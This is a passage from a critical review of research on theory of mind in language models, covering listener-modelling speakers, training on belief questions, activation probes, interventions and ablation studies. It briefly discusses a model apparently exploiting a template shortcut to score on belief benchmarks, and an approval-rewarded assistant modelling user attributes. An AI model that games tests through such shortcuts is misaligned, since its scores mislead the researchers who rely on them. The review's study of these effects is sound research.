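Researchers can also test the reverse, by training a model to estimate what its partner knows and then measuring whether it communicates better. If the two abilities rely on the same mechanisms, training either one should improve the other. The 2023 proposal covers only the effect of communication training on mental-state modelling, and post-training changes so much at once that other changes could explain an improvement. Those explanations would fit less well if a model trained only to infer beliefs then held better conversations.

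However, better information about a listener improves communication whatever its source. If a developer pasted the traveller's list of opened alerts into the assistant's prompt, the traveller would get better advice, but the assistant would have learned nothing. For each system below, it therefore matters which part the designer built and which the model learned.

### Getting to know a listener in a few exchanges

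Zhu, Neubig and Bisk (2021), in *Few-shot Language Coordination by Modeling Theory of Mind*, built a speaker model that has to adapt to unfamiliar listeners. The speaker describes one of ten pictures, and a listener tries to pick it out. The listeners are 120 small neural networks, each with a vocabulary of 5,000 words spread unevenly over ten languages. One listener's vocabulary might be mostly Greek with a little Italian, and the speaker has to infer this from the listener's choices over a session of 20 games.

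In each game, the system works as follows:

1. The speaker generates 50 captions for the target picture, five in each language.
2. A separate listener model takes the captions this listener has heard so far and the pictures it chose. It adjusts its parameters in five small steps to predict those choices better.
3. The adjusted model estimates, for each caption, the probability that this listener will choose the target.
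4. The speaker sends the caption with the highest probability, and the listener's response joins the record for the next game.

Five adjustments would normally teach a network very little, so Zhu and colleagues used model-agnostic meta-learning, which searches for starting parameters that a few adjustments can turn into a good model of a new listener. They found these parameters by training on 80 of the listeners and tested them on 20 others.

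The speaker succeeded in 58.2% of games, compared with 42.8% when it chose captions with a fixed listener model, as in a basic rational speech act speaker, and 37.4% when it sent its most probable caption. Some of the advantage over the fixed model could come from practice with 80 varied listeners, which would improve even a single prediction about the average new listener. But the listener model's predictions also became more accurate during a session, so it was learning about the individual listener.

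When Zhu and colleagues let the real listener evaluate the captions, success rose to 91.2%. The speaker could therefore produce suitable captions, and most of its remaining failures came from misjudging the listener.

In a second experiment, the speaker guided a listener through household tasks in a simulated home. It could give a broad instruction, such as to cool a wine bottle, or spell out each action. To discourage long-winded instructions, Zhu and colleagues chose the message m that maximised

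P(a* | o, m, D) × exp(−κ × C(m))

Here a* is the action the speaker wants, o is what the listener sees, D is the record of past exchanges, C(m) is the cost of the message, and κ sets how much cost matters.

Suppose a listener has been told to cool the bottle. In this example, with invented numbers, it has a 0.8 chance of going to the fridge without further help and a 0.95 chance if also told "walk to the fridge". A penalty for sending the extra message multiplies its value by 0.7, to about 0.67, so silence is better. If the listener instead goes to the microwave, it probably doesn't understand "cool". The listener model might then lower its estimate of the chance of success without help to 0.3, which would make the extra message worth sending.

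When words carried no penalty (κ = 0), the speaker nearly always spelled out every action. Like the plain description in the bicycle example, this habit works for almost everyone. When the penalty was very high (κ = 10), the speaker mostly gave broad instructions and did no better than one that chose its level of detail at random. It beat the random speaker at the lower penalties, but that is a weak baseline, and a sensible fixed habit might have done well too.

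This worked largely because Zhu and colleagues gave the listener model the same design as the real listeners and wrote the rule that turns its predictions into a choice of message. The network that wrote the captions did not get better at communicating. The listener model learned to represent only which words a partner understands, not what the partner believes about the world.

### Ranking sentences with an internal listener

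In *Computational Language Acquisition with Theory of Mind*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) put the listener model inside a speaker that was still learning English. The speaker had a vocabulary of 200 words and earned a reward when a fluent listener picked the right photograph. If the fluent listener was only moderately confident of its choice, it also gave the speaker a correct caption to learn from. Meanwhile, the listener model learned to predict the fluent listener's choices.

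The speaker proposes several sentences and ranks each sentence u for target picture x by

P_listener(x | u)^w × P_speaker(u)

The weight w sets the influence of the internal listener. In a hypothetical example, the speaker gives one sentence a probability of 0.02 and another 0.01, while the internal listener gives them a 0.5 and a 0.8 chance of being understood. The first sentence scores higher when w is 0 or 1, but the second scores higher when w is 1,000 because the listener's estimate then outweighs the speaker's probability.

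Liu and colleagues trained speakers with easy sets of random photographs and with hard sets of similar ones. For a picture of a girl holding a kitten, an easy alternative might show two sheep, and a hard one might show a woman hugging a cat. The table gives the percentage of correct picks.

| Internal listener | Trained on easy sets (%) | Trained on hard sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 81 |
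| Present but ignored (w = 0) | 85 | 83 |
| Equal weight (w = 1) | 88 | 85 |
| Dominant (w = 1,000) | 88 | 88 |
| Replaced by the real listener | 89 | 87 |

Giving the internal listener a dominant weight added three to five points over ignoring it. The paper states that equal weighting generally failed to help, although its results show gains of two or three points. The system also gained two to four points when the internal listener did not affect the choice of sentence, so part of the total improvement comes from other changes to the system, perhaps comparing several sentences before speaking.

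Training on hard sets of similar pictures mainly improved the speaker's language. Without an internal listener, speakers trained on these sets used longer and more fluent sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 80% to 86% depending on how Liu and colleagues measured similarity, compared with 81% after training on easy sets. The accuracy results may be mixed because the tests used easier pictures, which need less detail to tell apart. For example, a speaker can identify a cat among sheep without saying that it is grey.

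In each case the speaker had only one listener to learn about, so the internal listener could teach it to be clear but not to tell people apart. We also can't tell how much the speaker itself improved. Turning off the internal listener after training would show this, because any remaining advantage would come from the speaker.

### Language models that guess before they speak

Both studies used small networks built for a single game. Researchers have since tried similar ideas with general-purpose language models, which can describe a partner's state of mind in words.

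In *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained models for the SOTOPIA conversations, in which each character pursues a private goal. They stopped each training conversation after at most four turns. A model then wrote two guesses about what the characters believed, wanted or felt, and two possible remarks to follow each guess. The researchers simulated up to four more turns after each remark, and a judge scored how well both characters achieved their goals. They fine-tuned the model on the guesses and remarks that led to the highest scores.

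They also trained versions on the remarks alone and on the guesses alone. These are goal scores out of 10 for the 14 hardest scenes, with both characters played by the same kind of model:

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.96 | 5.26 | 4.22 |
| Prompted to write guesses first | 5.27 | 5.86 | 4.80 |
| Trained on remarks | 5.23 | 5.70 | 4.85 |
| Trained on guesses | 5.42 | 6.30 | 5.06 |
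| Trained on both | 5.88 | 6.32 | 5.68 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, more than half of the total gain came from the prompt, which the designers supplied without changing the model. Training on guesses added 0.44, and adding training on remarks made almost no further difference. For Llama, training on guesses added less than the prompt had, and in the full set of 90 scenes this training lowered the goal score from 6.67 to 6.46.

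Hwang and colleagues' training on guesses about mental states comes close to testing whether learning to infer those states improves conversation, but they selected the guesses for usefulness, not accuracy. In one of their scenes, two friends are camping with a single blanket. A guess that the other friend is cold could enter the training data because the remark after it worked, even if the friend wasn't cold. The guesses also covered the speaker's own state of mind, so some of the benefit may come from planning. A better test would compare each guess with the partner's hidden goal and train only on correct guesses.

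The advantage was also less reliable with untrained partners. Averaged over four sizes of untrained partner, the fully trained 7B model scored 4.29 on its own goal, compared with 4.02 for the prompted version. The trained 3B model scored 3.77, slightly below its prompted version's 3.85.

### Learning to predict a partner's thoughts

The most direct training of this kind rewards a model for predicting what its partner is thinking. Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *ToM2Vec*, had two copies of Qwen3-8B play games together. One copy, the partner, wrote out its reasoning before it acted, and the researchers recorded ten of its internal activation vectors at points spread through that reasoning. The other copy learned to produce ten vectors resembling the recorded ones from its own view of the game, without access to the partner's reasoning or private information. Its training minimised

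loss = 1 − average cosine similarity between predicted and recorded vectors

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, so a perfect prediction has a loss of 0. The training included no reward for winning. When the trained model plays, it generates ten vectors, then reasons and acts with them in its context.

As a comparison, Sivakumaran and colleagues trained another copy to describe the partner's reasoning in words.

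| Measure | Untrained | Trained to describe in words | ToM2Vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked, average score | 94.7 | 97.6 | 106.7 |
| Negotiations ending in a deal (%) | 62 | 64 | 71 |
| Decrypto, wins when decoding a teammate's clues (%) | 10.4 | 13.6 | 14.8 |
| Hanabi, score out of 25 | 8.9 | 10.6 | 11.3 |
| Naming what the partner thinks the model is doing (%) | 41.7 | 46.7 | 52.3 |
| Naming what the partner is trying to do (%) | 53.0 | 59.3 | 62.3 |

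The clearest gain was in Overcooked, where the players exchange no messages. The model also did better there with partners it hadn't trained with, gaining 17 points on average when paired with GPT-5.4. This is good evidence that practice predicting a partner improves coordination, but it is not yet evidence about communication.

Results were weaker in the games that involve communication. ToM2Vec was significantly better than the untrained model at decoding clues in Decrypto and at the hint-giving card game Hanabi, but not significantly better than the version trained to use words. The paper describes the increase in negotiated deals as significant, but its appendix reports a p-value of 0.078, above the paper's threshold of 0.05.

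Sivakumaran and colleagues also tested giving the agent its partner's intentions and next action, which raised the Overcooked score from 94.7 to 117.7 without any training. With ToM2Vec, the model learned to predict its partner and achieved about half of that gain. The designers specified where the prediction is made and what its target is, but no separate network makes it.

The last two rows of the table suggest that the model learned about its partner. Each question had six options, and the correct answers were the partner's own reports. A useful control would be to train the ten vectors on the model's own next thoughts instead of the partner's. If that worked equally well, the benefit might come from planning or from practice with the game.

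Sivakumaran and colleagues also report that accuracy on a false-belief test rose from 74% to 88%. One player stores ingredients in cupboards and leaves, a second player moves them, and the model has to predict where the first will look. The untrained model did equally well when its final answer was the majority of three attempts, so the gain doesn't require practice in reasoning about a partner's thoughts. The test also lacked a true-belief control, so a model could pass by always naming the original cupboard.

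### Rewarding correct answers about beliefs

Reinforcement learning on theory-of-mind questions involves no partner. The model reads a story, writes out its reasoning and receives a reward if its answer about a character's belief is correct. Since the designer adds no listener model, any improvement must come from changes in the model itself. Two studies from 2025 used very similar methods and reached almost opposite conclusions.

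Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, found large gains that carried over to other tests. Sneheel Sarangi and Hanan Salam, in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, found that the gains were limited to material similar to the training data. Both studies used Hi-ToM, a set of stories generated from templates in which people move an object and leave the room. Its questions range from first-order ("Where does Ana think it is?") to fourth-order ("Where does Ana think Ben thinks Cleo thinks Dan thinks it is?"). Both also used ExploreToM, a set of stories that a search program designs to be difficult for language models.

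| | Lu and colleagues | Sarangi and Salam |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters |
| Training questions | 3,200 from Hi-ToM and ExploreToM | 900 from each of Hi-ToM, ExploreToM and FANToM, in seven combinations |
| Fourth-order questions, absent from training | 28.8% to 82.8% (7B) | 34.2% to 94.2% (trained on Hi-ToM) |
| Other tests | ToMi: 54.7% to 74.0%; ExploreToM retold as fuller stories: 45.4% to 74.8% (both 7B) | OpenToM: 59.2% to between 56.9% and 61.8%; FANToM lists: 43.0% to between 40.9% and 45.9% |

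Model size can't explain the disagreement, because the 7-billion-parameter models gave different results in the two studies. The difference between the held-out tests is a better explanation. ToMi is another set of template stories about moved objects, and the retold ExploreToM stories keep the structure of the originals. OpenToM also has characters who don't see an object being moved, but its stories are longer and were written by a language model. Some of its questions require a further step, such as working out how full a character thinks a container is.

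The most informative results come from FANToM, a set of conversations that people join and leave, so some of them miss what others say. Training on questions with two possible answers raised accuracy on such questions from 27.0% to 91.5%. But when Sarangi and Salam asked the same model to list everyone who knew a certain fact, it did no better than before training. A model that had learned to keep track of who heard what should have improved on both kinds of question.

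Both studies found large improvements on fourth-order questions. Lu and colleagues interpret this as generalisation to harder problems, but Sarangi and Salam see it as a warning sign. Their model scored higher on fourth-order questions (94.2%) than on first-order ones (73.3%), although people find nested beliefs harder. They suspect their model exploited a pattern in the templates.

A simple rule could produce this reversal. Suppose five people watch an object and leave the room one at a time, and someone moves it after each departure. The correct answer to a nested question is where the object was when the first of the people it names left. A model could ignore the names and always answer with where the object was when the first of all five left. That answer is right whenever the question names that person, which is 20% of the time with one name, 40% with two, 60% with three and 80% with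 four. A model that Sarangi and Salam trained only on fourth-order questions scored 35.0%, 52.5%, 73.3% and 85.8% on first- to fourth-order questions. The match is only suggestive because Hi-ToM's stories are messier. But ignoring the names would lower accuracy on first-order questions, and this model's fell from 65.8% to 35.0%.

De Haan and colleagues cite a requirement that success on a valid test of theory of mind should not be explainable by an easier process. Lu and colleagues question whether these datasets meet it. After reinforcement learning, their 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote 88% less reasoning while its Hi-ToM score rose from 40.7% to 79.2%. Supervised fine-tuning on the answers alone did about as well as reinforcement learning in most cases. The larger models, however, kept writing out who had seen what. GPT-4o-mini's score on fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 77.3%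 when it read a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning with the concluding sentence removed, though the earlier steps may sometimes have given the answer away.

The negative result from 2025 may be due as much to the training data as to the use of small models, so it is less general than the paper's title implies. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) reports that shortcuts alone are enough to score up to 99% on some theory-of-mind training tasks. On four datasets built to exclude such shortcuts, reinforcement learning with written reasoning beat supervised fine-tuning, and it beat reinforcement learning without reasoning by 7% on average. Written reasoning therefore seems to matter more once the shortcuts are gone.

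These experiments largely do not test the link to communication. Lu and colleagues also tested mathematics, an unrelated skill, and found that reinforcement learning left the models' performance unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it to almost nothing. A further experiment could place the same trained models in conversations where the partner lacks some information. If their conversations improved but their mathematics did not, general ability would be a poor explanation for the improvement.

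The questions may also need to cover more than beliefs. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2026) addresses the gap that Gu and colleagues found between knowing what Mary knows and predicting what she will do. It trains models to write short if-then rules that connect the two, such as "if Noor thinks there is oat milk in the pitcher, she will use it to make the latte." A model that learned such rules well could predict that a traveller who missed the alert will walk to the wrong platform, but it would still need a reason to tell her.

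## Evidence from inside the models

The tests so far measure a model's output, which may not show what information the model has encoded about its partner. With open models, researchers can also record activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes a text. They can look for information about beliefs in these activations, change it, and see whether the model's answers change.

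This also allows a more direct test of the idea behind the 2023 proposal. If a model uses the same capacity to communicate and to model mental states, disabling the units it uses for one should harm the other.

### Reading a belief from activations

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for beliefs in Mistral-7B-Instruct, using a set of stories called BigToM. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers followed each version with one of two statements about what the pitcher contains, giving four combinations.

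| Noor sees the swap | Statement | True in fact | True according to Noor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | It contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | It contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | It contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | It contains oat milk | No | Yes |

They recorded the activations x at the last token and trained a probe to predict one of the last two columns:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

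The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability that the label is "yes". Training adjusts the weights and the constant until this probability is high when the label is "yes" and low when it is "no". The language model does not change. The researchers then test the probe on examples not used in its training.

Noor's view is harder for a probe to read than the facts. "Almond milk" is correct in both versions, so a probe for the facts can ignore what Noor saw. A probe for her view depends on how the statement and what she saw combine, and a weighted sum can't combine two separate signals in this way. If the probe succeeds, the network has probably combined them already.

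Zhu and colleagues trained separate probes for each attention head. Probes on many heads outside the first layers could predict whether the statement was true. On most heads, probes did no better than chance at predicting the character's view, but on a group of heads in the middle layers they were over 80% accurate. The model therefore contained some information about what Noor believes, as distinct from what is in the pitcher.

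### Why readable information may go unused

A probe can find information that plays no part in the model's answer. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) gives an example, using texts of the form "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe at the colour words perfectly distinguished colours in the sentence about Anna's belief from those in the sentence about reality.

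Steele and colleagues then found the part of the activations that controls which colour the model answers with, and swapped it between texts. Swapping a part they had identified using questions about Anna changed the answers about reality almost as strongly. The activations at the colour words distinguished belief from reality, but this part did not use the distinction to select an answer. The model selected the answer later, at the end of the question.

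Several checks help to show what a successful probe means:

- Researchers can shuffle the labels at random and train the probe again. A large probe has thousands of weights, so it may fit patterns unrelated to belief. If it also does well with shuffled labels, its original score means little.
- They can probe an untrained network of the same design, with random weights. Such a network still mixes the words it receives, and the mixture may be enough for a probe to recover the label. Only the improvement over this score reflects something the model learned.
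- They can change the wording. A probe for Noor's view might depend on the phrase "does not see", in which case it should fail when she is in another room.
- They can intervene on the activations and check whether the answers change as expected. Of these checks, only intervention tests whether the model uses the information. It needs a control of its own, such as an equally large change in a random direction.

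Zhu and colleagues ran such an intervention using directions they had found with their probes. The table gives Mistral's accuracy on questions about what a character believes. The last column again shows how much the answers depend on what the character saw.

| Change to the activations | True belief (%) | False belief (%) | Sum minus 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 28 |
| In a random direction | 97 | 33 | 30 |
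| Towards "true according to the character" | 96 | 30 | 26 |
| Away from "true in fact" | 84 | 49 | 33 |
| Towards "true according to the character but false in fact" | 85 | 66 | 51 |

The random change had almost no effect, so disturbing the network is not enough to improve its answers. Pushing towards the character's view didn't help either, even though probes could detect that view. Only pushing along the direction that contrasts her view with the facts made the model much more sensitive to what she had seen.

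This improvement did not extend to another test, in which the model had to infer a character's belief from her actions. The last intervention in the table raised accuracy on false beliefs from 22% to 44% but lowered it on true beliefs from 91% to 61%, so the sum minus 100 fell from 13 to 5. The intervention mostly made the model more inclined to attribute a false belief, much as the "think" vector did in the stories about Sean.

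### Size, tuning and wording

In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) trained probes on 12 models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families, again with BigToM stories. Probes could read the facts with 95% accuracy even from the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters. The character's view was much harder to read, with accuracy reaching about 60% for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model and about 80% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, which had been trained on nearly seven times as much text.

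Fine-tuning improved probe accuracy much more in smaller models. Accuracy rose by up to 29% from Llama-2-7B to its chat version and by up to 26% from Pythia-6.9B to its tuned version, but only marginally for Llama-2-70B.

If post-training only brings out an ability that the base model already has, a probe should find the character's belief before tuning. The largest model fits this prediction well but the smaller ones fit it less well, so tuning may have added something to them. Whatever it added did not require a listener, because the tuned Pythia model had only supervised fine-tuning. Llama-2's chat versions also had RLHF, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two stages.

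The tuned models may also have been more likely to assess the belief statement. Bortoletto and colleagues gave each model a story followed by a belief statement and recorded the activations at the end of the prompt. At that point, a model trained to answer questions might already be assessing the statement, while a base model might only be preparing to continue the text. The probe would then perform better on the tuned model even if both models had represented the story equally well.

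Probes trained on shuffled labels performed at chance. Bortoletto and colleagues also reduced the activations to a smaller set of numbers that captured most of their variation, and the probes usually kept most of their accuracy. This makes it less likely that the probes succeeded just because they had so many weights. Neither control tests how well a probe would do on an untrained network. Probe accuracy for Pythia was too low to distinguish clearly from the shuffled control.

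Small changes to the prompt affected how accurately probes could read the character's belief. Accuracy generally fell when the researchers inserted ten random tokens or added an irrelevant statement from another story. It also fell when they specified that the statement referred to the end of the story, which should have made the task clearer. Stating the character's initial belief improved accuracy. The models represented the facts of the story more reliably than the character's belief, with probe accuracy on the facts staying around 95% even when the irrelevant statement was added.

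Bortoletto and colleagues also tried to improve the models' answers by steering them with a vector built from pairs of contrasting completions. Llama-2-13B-chat's accuracy rose from 84% to 97% on true beliefs and from 56% to 94% on false ones. Unlike the intervention on Mistral, this also helped greatly when the model had to infer beliefs from actions. However, the vector may not be specific to beliefs, because it could include a general signal that an answer fits the story. Researchers could test this by applying the vector to the 2023 experiments' questions about outdated floor plans, which involve no one's beliefs.

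### One belief, step by step

Probes show where a model holds information about a belief, but not how the model arrives at it. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced the process in Llama-3-70B-Instruct and two other tuned models. Suppose Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the answer develops as follows:

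1. In layers 20 to 34, the activations at the names and containers carry markers of their order in the story. Carla is the second character and the cup is the second object.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the activations at "coffee" hold copies of both markers, along with a third that identifies coffee as the second drink. "Beer" has the corresponding markers for Bob and the bottle.
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so copies of their markers reach the end of the prompt. Attention finds the drink with matching markers and retrieves "second drink". Between layers 34 and 52, the activations there represent this position in the order, not the word "coffee".
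4. Between layers 52 and 56, the network uses the marker to find the second drink in the story and retrieve the word itself.

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. The network stores information at an earlier word along with a kind of address, and later uses a matching pointer to fetch it.

The evidence comes from copying activations from one story to another. The second story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, and its correct answer is the first drink, tea. The researchers copied the activations at the end of this prompt into the model's run on the original story. Copying them after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", because the activations already contained the word. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 made it answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The activations at these layers encoded "first drink", and beer is the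 first drink in the original story. A model that relied on loose associations between words would not be expected to make this mistake.

When the question is what Carla believes the *bottle* contains, the model should answer "beer" if the story says that she can observe Bob, and "unknown" otherwise. A sentence saying that she can observe him produces another marker, which the network holds in layers 10 to 23. Between layers 24 and 31, as the network processes later words, it retrieves information from this sentence that changes the answer. Prakash and colleagues are less certain what this information is, but their results are consistent with it being Bob's marker.

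Much of this mechanism is not specific to beliefs. A model could use the first four steps to answer "What did Carla put in the cup?" Only the visibility step depends on what Carla could know, which is explicit in the story. Characters in these stories who see nothing are also ignorant rather than mistaken. However, Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism extends to BigToM, where characters like Noor hold false beliefs.

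Steele and colleagues studied how models choose between a belief and a conflicting fact, the step that Carla's story leaves out. They found a component at the end of the question that selects what Anna believes about the cup, and another that selects its real colour. Removing the belief component from OLMo 2 7B reduced correct answers about her belief from 95.6% to zero, while removing a random component of the same size had almost no effect. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the belief component also worked when the text used "reckons" or "is convinced" instead of "believes".

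The components were present in base versions of OLMo 2, Mistral and Qwen, which were given a few worked examples in the prompt. Text prediction had therefore given these models a way to separate someone's belief from reality, without any reward for cooperation. These texts stated Anna's belief, but in separate tests the models also had to infer a belief from what a character saw. Steele and colleagues found that the three models they tested with 3 billion parameters failed to do this reliably, while the three with 7 billion succeeded.

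### Whether the two abilities share machinery

None of these experiments measured communication. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested whether theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning use the same parts of a model. Brain imaging suggests that the two overlap in people, but nothing in a language model's design requires them to.

They first compared scores across 48 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using 22 theory-of-mind datasets and 16 pragmatics datasets. The pragmatics datasets covered topics such as irony, metaphor and indirect answers. Every question was multiple choice, and a model's answer was the option it gave the highest average log-probability per token.

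Average scores on pragmatics and theory of mind correlated at r = 0.68, so either one accounts for about 46% of the variation in the other. Theory-of-mind scores also predicted pragmatics scores better than general language scores did. The language scores came from BLiMP, the grammar benchmark, and SNLI, which tests whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another. Models also did about equally well on both abilities after adjusting for features such as size and tuning. This similarity is weak evidence that the abilities share a mechanism, because unrelated tests can be equally difficult and the estimate of the difference was very imprecise.

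General ability could still explain much of the correlation. The analysis that compared predictors accounted for model size, but only in three bands, and the band of smallest models ran from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Within a band, a theory-of-mind score may partly reflect the model's size. Grammar is also a poor stand-in for general ability, because models master it early in training. A better comparison would use a demanding unrelated test, such as mathematics.

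Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for shared mechanisms directly, using a method from brain imaging. They contrasted stories that require theory of mind, including false-belief stories like Sean's, with similar stories that don't, including some about outdated information, such as an old bus timetable.

The researchers used four sets of stories, with 100 new examples of each type written by GPT-5:

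- Latent beliefs: false beliefs and unfulfilled desires, contrasted with outdated pictures, physical descriptions and mechanical causes.
- Communicative intent: deceptive and ironic remarks, contrasted with literal and meaningless ones.
- Economic games: questions about why a player acted, contrasted with questions about how much money each player received.
- Moral intent: knowingly harming someone, contrasted with accidentally harming oneself.

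For each unit in the network, they compared its activation on the two kinds of story just before the model answered:

t = (mean for theory-of-mind stories − mean for control stories) / standard error of the difference

They selected the units with the largest significant differences, up to 1% of all units, and set them to zero. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of units that responded least to the contrast. A stricter selection method required a unit to distinguish every type of theory-of-mind story in a set from every type of control story. The four sets, alone and in various combinations, gave eight ways of choosing units.

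The experiment covered 20 models, each tested on datasets where it had originally scored above chance. These are the average results over all models and all eight methods:

| Comparison | Estimate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to theory of mind | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| Harm to theory of mind beyond the control ablation | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Harm to pragmatics | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
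| Harm to pragmatics beyond the control ablation | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Harm to general language | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 |
| Harm to pragmatics beyond harm to general language | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 |

Ablating the selected units harmed both abilities more than the control ablation did, as we would expect if the two abilities shared machinery. But the extra harm was small. If the estimates are changes in log-odds, as is usual for this type of regression, a model with 70% accuracy on theory of mind would fall to about 64% after the main ablation and about 66% after the control. Most of the damage would therefore come from disabling that many units, regardless of which ones.

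The last two rows weaken the case that these units are specific to social reasoning. Tsvilodub and colleagues found no credible harm to general language, but the effect there was not credibly different from the harm to pragmatics. With only two language datasets, the estimates are too imprecise to tell whether the units matter more for understanding speakers than for processing language in general.

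The average also hides large differences between the sets of stories. In this table, a negative number means the main ablation did less harm than the control.

| Stories used to select units | Extra harm to theory of mind | Extra harm to pragmatics | Harm to general language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic games | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Latent beliefs | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Latent beliefs, strict | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
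| All four sets | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Communicative intent | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| Communicative intent, strict | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.03 |
| Latent beliefs and communicative intent, strict | −0.04 | −0.10 | 0.04 |
| Moral intent | −0.11 | −0.08 | 0.08 |

Only the first three methods produced the predicted pattern, and the third did so marginally. Ablating the economic-game units had by far the largest effect, but it was also the only ablation that caused credible harm to general language. The moral-intent units responded very consistently to new stories of the same type, yet ablating them did no more damage than the control. This is another case where units carry information but there is no evidence that the model relies on it for these tasks.

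The failure of the communicative-intent units matters most for the 2023 proposal, because these units came from stories about what speakers mean. Of the four sets, this one should be the most likely to identify mechanisms that pragmatics shares with theory of mind. Tsvilodub and colleagues find the result puzzling.

The format of the questions may explain this result. In this set, the model had to label each remark as literal, deceitful, ironic or meaningless. The correct label was always "deceitful" or "ironic" for the theory-of-mind stories and always "literal" or "meaningless" for the controls. Units that merely help produce one of these answer words could therefore pass the selection test. Many of the selected units were in the last layers, where we might expect such units. Researchers could check this by labelling the options with arbitrary letters and changing their order between questions.

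Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested 13 of the models on entity tracking, in which the model reads what several boxes contain and then names the contents of one. Ablating the theory-of-mind units harmed entity tracking about as much as theory of mind and pragmatics, and with most methods of selecting the units, it harmed entity tracking the most. It harmed performance on analogies less consistently. Keeping track of boxes doesn't require modeling anyone's mind, so part of what theory of mind and pragmatics share may be a general capacity to remember which things go together. This fits the lookback results, in which a model finds Carla's coffee by matching markers for a person, an object and a drink.

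The study therefore offers some evidence that the two abilities overlap inside these models, but weaker evidence that they share a model of other minds. The models only had to interpret written remarks and never had to make a partner understand something, so the results don't show whether the same units would matter when a model chooses its own words.

### What a chat model represents about its user

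The 2023 proposal depends on training with a user, so looking for a user's beliefs inside the models would be more revealing than looking for the beliefs of characters like Noor and Carla.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) found what they call a "user model" in a prominent open-source chat model. They could extract information related to the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the model's internal state. Their dashboard shows users this information during a conversation and lets them change it, which changes how the chatbot behaves. Participants appreciated seeing the information, which helped them expose biased behaviour.

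The dashboard's controls intervene on the model, so they provide more evidence than a probe alone could. But age and education are attributes, not beliefs. Opening an alert changes the traveller's belief about the platform but not her age. A model could infer her age and education perfectly and still send her to the wrong part of the train because it hadn't tracked that belief.

A user's attributes can still help a model choose its reply, as with the bicycle assistant and the gameable users. An assistant rewarded for approval might therefore learn to model such attributes without learning to track what anyone knows.

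Researchers could use the record of the traveller's alerts to look for beliefs instead. They could keep the traveller and her message the same, change only what has reached her, and train a probe to predict whether she knows about the platform change. But in versions A and B of the earlier test, a probe could score 100% just by detecting which alert is open.

The same probe would get versions C and D wrong, because in those versions her brother opened the alert. A probe that still worked on them would be detecting something closer to what she knows. Researchers could then change that part of the activations and see whether the assistant switches from the platform to the carriages.

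Researchers should also test the probe on what another passenger knows. If it can't distinguish that passenger's knowledge from the traveller's, it may be detecting only that someone in the text has missed something, an error similar to OLMo 2's confusion between Sean and Anna.

### Probing before and after communication training

To find out whether communication training builds such a representation, researchers would need to examine the same model before and after that training. The closest of these studies are by Bortoletto and colleagues, who compared base models with their tuned versions, and Steele and colleagues, who did the same for Qwen2.5-7B. Both examined general post-training, so neither isolates the effect of practice at communicating with a partner.

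Steele and colleagues found that tuning can change how a model handles beliefs internally. They compared beliefs that a text states with beliefs that must be inferred from what a character saw. In base models, the part of the activations that controlled one kind of belief also controlled the other, with 74% to 97% of its original effect. After Qwen's tuning, the part that controlled stated beliefs had only 47% of its effect on inferred ones, while the part that controlled inferred beliefs still had 89% of its effect on stated ones. The tuned version of OLMo 2 showed no such imbalance, so tuning does not always produce it.

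The 20 models in the ablation experiment form ten pairs of base and tuned models, so they could be compared in a similar way. Tsvilodub and colleagues accounted for whether a model was tuned, but did not report whether tuning changed the effects of ablation. If cooperative training links the two abilities more closely, ablating the theory-of-mind units should impair pragmatics more in the tuned model of each pair than in the base model.

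A training experiment could go further by using the three copies described earlier, two that practise with partners and one that practises mathematics. Researchers would train a new probe for each copy, because training can change how a network stores information without removing it. They would test all the probes on the same new conversations and run the same interventions on the original model and every copy.

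These measurements could help show whether training creates an ability or brings out one the model already had. If probes read the traveller's knowledge equally well before and after training, but changing that information affected only the trained model's replies, training would have taught the model to use something it already represented. If probes found her knowledge only in the copy that had practised with differently informed partners, and interventions on it changed that copy's replies, this would be much better evidence that learning to communicate had taught the model to represent what its partner knows.
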